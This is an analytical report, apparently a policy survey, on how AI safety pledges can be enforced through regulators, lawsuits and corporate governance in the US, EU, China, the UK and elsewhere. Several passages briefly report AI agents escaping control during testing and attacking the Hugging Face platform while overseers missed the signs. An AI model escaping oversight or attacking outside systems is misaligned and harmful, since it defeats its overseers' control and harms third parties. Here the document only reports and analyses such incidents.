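The FTC's inquiry is the furthest from reaching court. It opened in the summer, and the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October. Individuals at other AI companies have also received demands. Each company's subpoena runs to 50 pages and covers marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. An agency preparing a deception case would want both,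 because it has to compare what a company told the public with what it did. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, quoted OpenAI as saying it would "engage constructively with the FTC". The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Its chairman also helps to run the task force that oversees the accord.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October in eight separate state courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. They allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe while it reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. A similar approach won $942 million from Meta. These suits concern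 harm to the people who use the product, which is where consumer law is strongest. A win for the states would therefore be better evidence that a company can be punished for claiming "ChatGPT is safe" than for breaking a promise to test for pathogens. As of the latest reports, the states had only filed their complaints.

California's suit against OpenAI is the best test so far of deception law applied to a safety promise. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)) and sued on 16 November (Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026)). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran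 its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". Bonta argues that OpenAI instead missed or ignored weeks of signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. Strict control is a matter of degree, so OpenAI may well argue that the phrase was too general to be false. "Constant" oversight is harder to defend if nobody noticed for days. The suit also alleges a public nuisance, which does not require a promise, so Bonta could win without a court ever deciding whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive.

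The nonprofits' suit of 12 November has even less to do with promises. Four groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Unusually, the plaintiffs agree with the defendants about the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the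 chief executives' warnings of catastrophe and adds that "Defendants are not wrong". If this argument succeeds, a company's frank warning about risk becomes evidence against it, and company lawyers will probably advise giving fewer warnings.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked a judge for something closer to an enforced pause, an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November, and that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only with more safeguards. The suit may have contributed to that pause, but OpenAI had already put its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold in August.

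Bot Mutiny notes that plaintiffs in another suit allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. A company that joins a group pause pledge in the United States might therefore be sued for keeping it as well as for breaking it.

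### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, avoids several weaknesses of deception law. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", those with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, implement and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights.

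The law also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For the untested model, the attorney general would have to show only that the framework promised a test and that the company skipped it, not that any customer cared or lost money. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exemption does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

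The penalty is small for companies of this size. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally, and the state now receives confidential summaries instead. If holding a model back for a month would cost a developer $100 million, even a $1 million penalty it was certain to pay would not make it wait, though bad publicity from a lawsuit might.

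SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework. The company must review the document at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state does not have to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A developer could therefore delete its promise to test for biological weapons, explain that rivals do not test either, and lawfully release the model untested. It would break the law only if it skipped the test while the promise was still in place. The publication rule does make retreats easier to spot, since outsiders would otherwise have to compare the old and new versions themselves.

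The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already alleged a violation of this rule. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that the company had committed to publishing, including for loss of control over its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The caption of Bonta's November suit cites the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. He may have preferred the older unfair competition law because its penalties can multiply and judges know it well. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack. The request was easy to make, but a stronger law would bind OpenAI along with everyone else.

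New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change with their reasons. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this ban, which was in effect a pause pledge written into law. Both states still require developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company with a weak framework can comply fully, while an ambitious framework brings more legal risk. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws, as Duball notes, so neither statute is certain to last.

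### The European Code of Practice

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers.

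The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. One that does not sign has to show compliance another way, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office expects to see this work done. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code loses its easiest proof of compliance, though the breach is not automatically an offence. The Commission can also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

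The safety chapter contains the closest thing to an enforceable pause pledge in any of these systems. Signatories define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and commit to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. Companies set their own criteria, as they did in Seoul, but the chapter also requires them to give the AI Office their unredacted framework, and any update within five business days, with a record of what changed and why. The public may see only a summary.

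OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it is still bound by the Act's underlying duties. Meta reportedly drafted the 2026 accord, which has no legal force, after refusing the one code backed by fines. Even if its objections to the Code were sincere, its signature in Washington does not look like a costly signal.

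The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $10 billion in annual sales could owe $300 million, 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

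So far the Commission has only asked questions. Its first formal requests, sent on 24 August, covered security, outside evaluators' access and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies have to answer, and they can be fined just for ignoring a repeated request. OpenAI and Anthropic then voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and was reportedly preparing formal proceedings that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

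The Act may not support those proceedings, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as failures of risk assessment, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

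Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it, provided that the commitment is not just an aspiration but "firm and is capable of being verified", and that the breach could change what an average consumer buys. The American test is similar, but the European statute itself exempts vague commitments. EU rules on environmental promises are now stricter. Since September 2026, a company that advertises a future environmental target has needed a detailed public plan and regular checks by an independent expert. No similar rule covers AI safety promises, though this one would suit them rather well.

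### China

China has more binding rules on generative AI than the United States, and most of them concern the content that models produce for the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. Companies complete the filing before they launch, so in practice it works much like a licence.

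A technical standard sets out much of the testing. Its 2024 version requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The company draws a sample of 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. A version of this became a national standard in 2025. These requirements are more precise than anything in SB 53, but they are mostly about content, and a model could meet them without a serious test of whether it helps with pathogens.

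Once a service is running, the CAC can also demand explanations of its training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend the service. The cybersecurity and data laws also allow fines. Regulators use these powers on a large scale. In a campaign in the spring of 2025, the CAC reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. But the Interim Measures exclude research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China, so they would largely not cover an escape during internal testing or an open-weight model offered only abroad.

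The industry alliance's commitments of December 2024 do not appear to have any legal consequence of their own. Their text sets no penalty, and neither the CAC's rules nor the AI standards make breaching them an offence. If a signatory skipped a promised test that the filing rules also required, the CAC could punish it under those rules. For a promise that goes beyond the filing rules, such as appointing a leader responsible for AI safety, the most plausible legal basis for punishment is China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which forbids misleading publicity about a product. Penalties include fines of up to 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000) and, in serious cases, loss of the business licence. There is no well-known case of a regulator using this law against a broken AI safety promise.

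The ministry behind the alliance can still pressure a signatory without citing any law, for example by summoning its executives for a talk or delaying an approval. Outsiders would probably never learn that this had happened, or which promise it was about.

### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The two hosts of the Seoul summit have taken different approaches. In the United Kingdom, the most direct way to punish a broken pledge is through consumer law. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide without going to court that a business has misled consumers, and to fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. That is a heavier sanction than the AI Act's, but the regulator would face the familiar difficulty of showing that a safety pledge affected what consumers chose.

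South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A public order to correct a failing would damage Naver or Samsung far more than the fine.

### One broken promise in each system

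The table uses the earlier example of a developer that promised in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then released one untested. The company is assumed to be large enough for each law to apply and to sell its model in each place.

| System | Who could act | Ground | Maximum penalty | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | FTC | Deceptive claim under section 5 | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of the order | Inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic; no charges |
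| US, states | State attorneys general | Deceptive claim under state consumer law | Varies; $2,500 per violation in California | Suits pending against OpenAI over other safety claims |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | Failure to follow its own framework | $1 million per violation | A watchdog's allegation against OpenAI; no known suit under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | Failure to follow its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; in force from January 2027 |
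| EU, AI Act | European Commission | Failure to assess and reduce systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information; formal proceedings reportedly in preparation |
| EU, consumer law | National consumer authorities | Breach of a firm, verifiable commitment in a code that the company advertised | Varies by country; at least 4% of turnover in some cross-border cases | None known for an AI safety pledge |
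| China, AI rules | CAC | Only if the filing rules also required the test, which is doubtful | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Many actions over filing and content; none known over a broken pledge |
| China, competition law | Market regulators | Misleading publicity | 2 million yuan and loss of the business licence | None known for an AI safety pledge |
| UK | Competition and Markets Authority | Misleading commercial practice | 10% of worldwide turnover | None known for an AI safety pledge |
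| South Korea | Science ministry | Failure to assess and reduce risk | Order to correct the failing, then 30 million won | None known; grace period on fines |

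## Company charters and ownership: who can hold directors to a pledge

Regulators usually learn of a broken pledge after the model has been released. Directors can stop the release, and whoever appoints them can replace them if they don't. How much outsiders can rely on this depends on whom the directors answer to and whether those people would lose anything if the company broke the pledge.

### What directors owe in Delaware

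Delaware law governs the boards of most large American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders, and people outside the company cannot enforce those duties. Judges rarely overturn a decision by informed directors who had nothing personal to gain from it. This "business judgment rule" protects a board that skips a promised test after careful consideration, as well as one that delays a model for more testing, as long as the board that delays can argue that doing so will benefit the company in the long run.

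Stockholders have a stronger case when a board ignores safety altogether. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Directors facing such a case would want to point to a board committee like the one in the 2026 accord's fourth layer, so they have a selfish reason to set one up, whatever they intend to do with the reports.

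Directors also breach their duty if they knowingly let the company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. Meta's stockholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of letting Facebook violate its 2012 FTC order, and the directors settled in 2025 for $190 million. This could give California's SB 53 more force than its $1 million fine alone, because stockholders could also bring a claim against a board that knowingly let the company break its own safety framework. They would have no such claim if the company broke a purely voluntary pledge.

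Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). They can therefore withhold a model for the public's benefit without having to claim that doing so will be profitable. But they can also release it, because a court will accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably strike. Under the statute governing these corporations, directors owe no duty to the people the company affects, so someone harmed by the model could not sue them for balancing these interests badly.

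Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, before it listed, stockholders needed roughly $19 billion in shares to sue. Since its public offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), about 24,000 shares have been enough. A small fund that cared about safety could afford that, but it would probably lose because the test is so lenient towards directors.

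A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. In Delaware, this takes only a majority vote of the stockholders unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024 without announcing it. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, obtained several commitments from it. The directors of the business must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profit, when they decide questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order changes to a model or stop its release. The company must also notify the attorneys general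 before significantly changing its governance.

On paper, this is much stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because it leaves nothing to balance against safety. Public officials can also enforce it, and they don't lose money when a release is late. But at the reorganisation, every foundation director except the safety committee's chair also sat on the board of the business, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves. The undertakings may not last either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

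Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of its seven directors; a single share owned by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the general vote, which decides the other three seats (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, have no general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, and that the share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days.

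Anthropic's trust cannot order a test or stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the company's charter gives them advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Otherwise, their main power is to replace directors. If Anthropic were about to break a safety promise, the trustees would have to find out, agree that it mattered and install a new majority, possibly within days. OpenAI's committee could block the release directly.

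Critics have long doubted that the trust could survive a serious disagreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. In October 2026, loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, then read the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the structure protects the trust well from outside investors but poorly from the people it is supposed to watch. A listed company would at least have to disclose any change to its charter.

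The founders also have some influence over who oversees them. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*), which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee. Anthropic does have a separate safety and risk committee with two outside directors, which may already satisfy the accord's fourth layer.

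Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public purpose every two years. Anthropic has promised to report annually and in public, and the trustees wrote a closing commentary for its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", but Anthropic itself chose the measures of success.

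### Founders who control the vote

Google, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of the foundation or the trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, and Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. Zuckerberg could defeat a proposal to make Meta publish its auditor's findings even if every other stockholder voted for it. Meta's directors can refuse his requests, but he can replace them at the next election.

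Founder control does have one advantage for a pledge, which is that a founder who wants to keep an expensive promise can ignore investors who would rather break it, while the chief executive of a company with scattered owners might lose the job. But outsiders then depend on one person's intentions, which can change suddenly. Texas, where SpaceX moved its incorporation in 2024, also lets large companies require stockholders to own a minimum share of the stock, set as high as 3%, before they can sue on the company's behalf.

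### China

Article 20 of China's revised Company Law, in effect since July 2024, requires companies to fully consider the interests of employees, consumers and others, as well as the public interest, and to accept social responsibility. This sounds like a public benefit corporation's duty, and it applies to every company, but the law provides no specific way to enforce it. Article 191 might be more useful to a victim, because it makes directors personally liable to outsiders they harm deliberately or through gross negligence in the course of their work. Delaware's company statute has nothing similar, although American victims can sometimes sue directors under other laws. There is no well-known case of anyone using Article 191 over an AI model.

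The law also gives the Communist Party a place inside companies. Article 18 requires any company to provide the conditions for a Party organisation to carry out its activities. In state-owned and state-controlled companies, Article 170 also gives the Party organisation a leading role and has it discuss major business decisions. At China Mobile's state-owned parent, for example, the Party committee would probably discuss whether to abandon a dangerous model before the board considered the question. The committee could hold managers to the alliance's commitments more firmly than any American stockholder could, or tell them to carry on with the model, and outsiders would not see the discussion or the reasons.

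The Chinese state sometimes takes a "special management share" in a private technology company, usually about 1% of a subsidiary, which gives officials influence inside the company and can come with a board seat. A state-backed fund took such a stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou in 2023, and another holds one in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The known examples are mostly at businesses that distribute news and video, so they are better evidence of who can control content than of who would stop a model that was good at designing pathogens.

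Of the three best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek is the simplest case because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, both controls and runs it, so the law on shareholder suits is of little practical use. At Alibaba, a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate a majority of the parent company's board. Anthropic's trust has a similar power, but the Partnership's members are insiders who own shares in the company. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, has several funds backed by city governments among its shareholders. These funds could press it to keep the promise it made in Seoul to stop in extreme cases, but cities that invest in a local AI champion generally want it to grow.

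### France and the Gulf

French law leaves Mistral AI unusually free to decide how it is governed. As a simplified joint-stock company, it must have a president, but its articles settle nearly everything else. Since 2019, every French company has had to be run in its own interest while "taking into consideration" social and environmental issues, a duty about as hard to enforce as China's Article 20.

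France also offers a stricter option, the *société à mission*. The company writes social or environmental objectives into its articles, sets up a committee to monitor them and has an independent body check its progress. If it falls short, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to strip it of the title. The penalty is mild, but members of the public might be able to seek it, though they could never sue an American board over how it balances competing interests. Mistral AI does not appear to have adopted the status. It would have to change its legal form to sell shares to the public, which would be a good time to adopt it.

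G42, an Abu Dhabi developer that signed the Seoul commitments, has close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs the company, and the state investor Mubadala owns part of it. The government would hardly need company law to make G42 keep a promise. But G42 has also accepted some obligations to outsiders. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat, under a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI that came with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The agreement's text is not public.

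The table shows who can normally sue directors on a company's behalf. Meeting the requirement only gets a shareholder into court.

| Law | Developer | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, ordinary corporation | Google (through Alphabet) | Any stockholder who owned shares at the time |
| Delaware, public benefit corporation | OpenAI, Anthropic | For bad balancing, holders of 2%, or of $2 million in shares if the company is listed and that is less |
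| Texas | xAI (through SpaceX) | Stockholders, but a large company may require them to hold up to 3% |
| Cayman Islands | Alibaba | Shareholders in narrow cases, such as fraud by those in control |
| China, limited company | DeepSeek | Any shareholder |
| China, joint-stock company | Zhipu | Holders of 1% for at least 180 days |
| France | Mistral AI | Any shareholder |

### Borrowing another country's law

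If a company's home law gives outsiders little reason to trust it, the company can submit to another country's law. The legal scholar John Coffee and the economist René Stulz developed this idea, known as the bonding hypothesis, in 1999. They argued that a company from a country with weak investor protection lists its shares in New York partly so that American regulators and courts can punish it for cheating. Dishonest companies risk more punishment by listing than honest ones do, which makes listing a credible signal of honesty.

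Share prices seemed to support them. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found in 2004 that foreign companies listed in the United States were worth about 16.5% more, relative to their assets, than similar companies without a US listing. But investors might have paid more because a New York listing brings publicity and attention from analysts, and better companies may have been more likely to list.

Jordan Siegel tested the legal explanation more directly in *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (2005). He first found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and private investors had rarely enforced American law effectively against foreign companies with US listings. He then studied Mexican companies around the economic crisis that followed the peso's collapse in December 1994. A crisis is a good test because it strongly tempts controlling owners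 to take assets from their companies while they still can. Some owners of US-listed companies took assets and went unpunished. Others kept a clean record, and their companies later had better long-term access to outside finance.

Siegel concluded that reputational bonding explained the success of these listings better than legal bonding. The listing did not stop owners from stealing, but it made honest behaviour more visible, and investors rewarded companies whose owners had not stolen. His study covered one country, and the honest companies may have been better run in other ways. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (2018), which he wrote with Licht and others, is consistent with this conclusion. In 2010 the US Supreme Court signalled that it would shield foreign companies from many investors' lawsuits. If investors had valued the threat of those suits, the shares of US-listed foreign companies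 should have fallen, but they held steady or rose.

Legal bonding still has some value. In 2024 Alibaba agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle an American class action that accused it of misleading investors about its treatment of merchants. Hong Kong can also hold mainland companies to account. In 2012 a court there ordered Hontex, a Chinese textile maker that had published false figures in its prospectus, to offer investors about HK$1 billion for their shares. The regulator had acted quickly enough to freeze much of the money from the share sale before it could leave the city.

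Zhipu and its rival MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Untrue statements in a Hong Kong prospectus can lead to civil claims and criminal charges, so a false claim about safety testing is riskier for them than for DeepSeek, which is unlisted. But Hong Kong has no American-style class actions, and mainland rules restrict which documents Chinese companies can give regulators abroad. If Siegel is right, investors will probably learn more from how Zhipu behaves when keeping a promise becomes expensive than from its listing.

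A bigger difficulty in applying this research to safety pledges is that a developer's shareholders may gain when it skips a test to launch sooner, while the people at risk mostly own no shares. When a Mexican owner stole from a company, the other shareholders had every reason to complain because they were the victims.

### What Anthropic's prospectus makes punishable

Anthropic's listing is a domestic form of bonding, since the company accepted stricter American rules that it could have avoided by staying private. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false claim in the registration statement without having to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. Suppose the company had falsely claimed in it to test every model for biological risks, and the share price fell from $83 to $73 when the truth came out. Buyers of the 1.127 billion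 shares sold could claim up to about $11.3 billion, over 11,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, but they could claim nothing if the price didn't fall.

The law punishes false statements more readily than changed plans, and the prospectus's main safety commitment gives the company a lot of discretion. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders, in a letter to investors, keep the option of moving more slowly to make their systems safer, even if this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic would not break this commitment if it never slowed down. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as indicating that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

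Prospectuses also give companies a reason to be frank about danger, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has warned investors about. Vonk notes that the first risk Anthropic lists is that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again. But a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the document contains little about the risks to everyone else.

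An outsider may learn more from the sections on money, because they show what a pause would cost. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than it has to pay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long delay to a major model could therefore reduce Anthropic's financing as well as its sales.

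The offering eased some of this pressure. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from it and a private share sale, enough to cover those commitments even if revenue fell sharply for a while. Its board can afford to hold back a model for several months, but the company will now have to report the lost revenue to its stockholders every quarter.

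## Cross-country studies of voluntary codes in other industries

Only 33 companies signed any of the four group pledges at launch, and the oldest pledge dates from 2023, so there is little data for statistical analysis. Clothing, electronics, chemical and nuclear companies have had voluntary codes for much longer, in countries with very different courts and newspapers, and researchers have studied how well the companies kept them.

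### Press freedom and factory codes

Large brands usually require their suppliers to accept a code of conduct on working conditions, and send auditors to check. No law requires these codes, but a factory that wants the brand's orders has little choice but to accept one. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) compared how well factories in different countries followed these codes. It used one large auditing firm's records of 44,383 audits from 2004 to 2009, which covered 21,836 establishments in 47 countries. The establishments belonged to 12 industries, most commonly clothing, and supplied 511 buyers.

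The researchers measured adherence by counting the violations auditors recorded in each audit. They included only rules that applied in the same way everywhere, which covered child labour, forced labour, working hours, health and safety, minimum wages, discipline, foreign workers and illegal subcontracting. They left out the right to form a union because auditors applied it differently from country to country. Auditors recorded an average of 6.4 violations per audit.

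The table shows how many fewer violations auditors found when each condition was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average case and a fairly high one. The estimates control for the income of the factory's country, the industry, the year, who paid for the audit and how often the auditors had visited before.

| Condition | How the researchers measured it | Violations per audit |
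|---|---|---|
| Press freedom in the factory's country | Annual index from Reporters Without Borders | 1.71 fewer (27%) |
| Public attitudes in the buyer's country | Six survey questions, mostly about the environment | 0.99 fewer (16%) |
| Labour law in the factory's country | Score for legal rights to unionise, strike and bargain, as of 2002 | 0.41 fewer (6%) |
| Treaties the factory's country has joined | Number of International Labour Organization conventions ratified | 0.28 fewer (4%), of borderline significance |
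| Activist pressure in the factory's country | International non-governmental organisations per million people | 0.21 fewer (3%), not significant |
| Wealth of the buyer's country | Income per person | 0.17 fewer (3%), not significant in some versions |

Press freedom had by far the strongest association with violations. The estimates imply that a factory in the country with the freest press would have about 56% fewer violations than a similar factory in the country with the least free press. Toffel and colleagues suspect that a free press makes it easier to catch offenders and damage their reputations. That fits the formula for when keeping a promise is worthwhile. The true gap could be wider, because auditors may miss more violations in countries where workers are afraid to talk.

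Nearly two-thirds of the audits took place in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, so this result depends heavily on the contrast between China and everywhere else. The result for buyers' attitudes is even less certain. Almost all the buyers were American, German or Canadian, and Germany had the lowest score of any buyer country on questions such as whether people would accept higher taxes to prevent pollution. Any other difference between German buyers and the rest, such as the products they order, could produce the same pattern.

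A more basic limit is that every factory in the study already had a code and an auditor, so Toffel and colleagues do not claim that codes improve working conditions. They show only where factories comply more closely with their codes. A free press might reduce violations just as much at factories without one.

Violations also varied less between countries than among factories in the same country, with a variance of 2.58 between countries and 31.60 within them. Knowing only that a factory was in China or the United States would therefore give a poor idea of how it treated its workers. Judging DeepSeek or Meta by its home country alone could easily be just as misleading.

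Auditors recorded about two more violations per factory visit when the buyer paid them than when the factory did, and experiments have tested this pattern more strictly. The result is directly relevant to the 2026 accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, used similar records on 4,940 suppliers in 66 countries to find out which ones improved from one audit to the next. Suppliers improved more in countries with a free press and many international organisations. The researchers combined these two conditions because they were so closely correlated. Better-trained auditors also helped, except where pressure from the press and these organisations was already strong.

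Suppliers also improved more when they knew the audit date in advance. Hugill and colleagues interpret advance notice as a sign of trust that suppliers repay by cooperating. But suppliers could also use the time to hide violations, which would look like improvement in the auditor's records.

### One company's suppliers in twelve countries

Differences between buyers can blur a comparison of countries, so it helps to follow one buyer with one code. Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues, in *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, did this with the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP). They analysed the latest audits of 137 supplier factories that HP had audited at least twice between 2005 and 2009. The factories were in 12 countries, which the researchers sorted into three groups:

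- five high-income countries or territories with effective regulators: Singapore, Taiwan, the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary;
- six developing countries with weaker regulators but mostly some freedom for unions and campaigners: Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines;
- China, which had regulators of similar strength to the second group but much less freedom for independent organisations.

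| Share of audited items that complied | China | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 54% | 84% | 94% |
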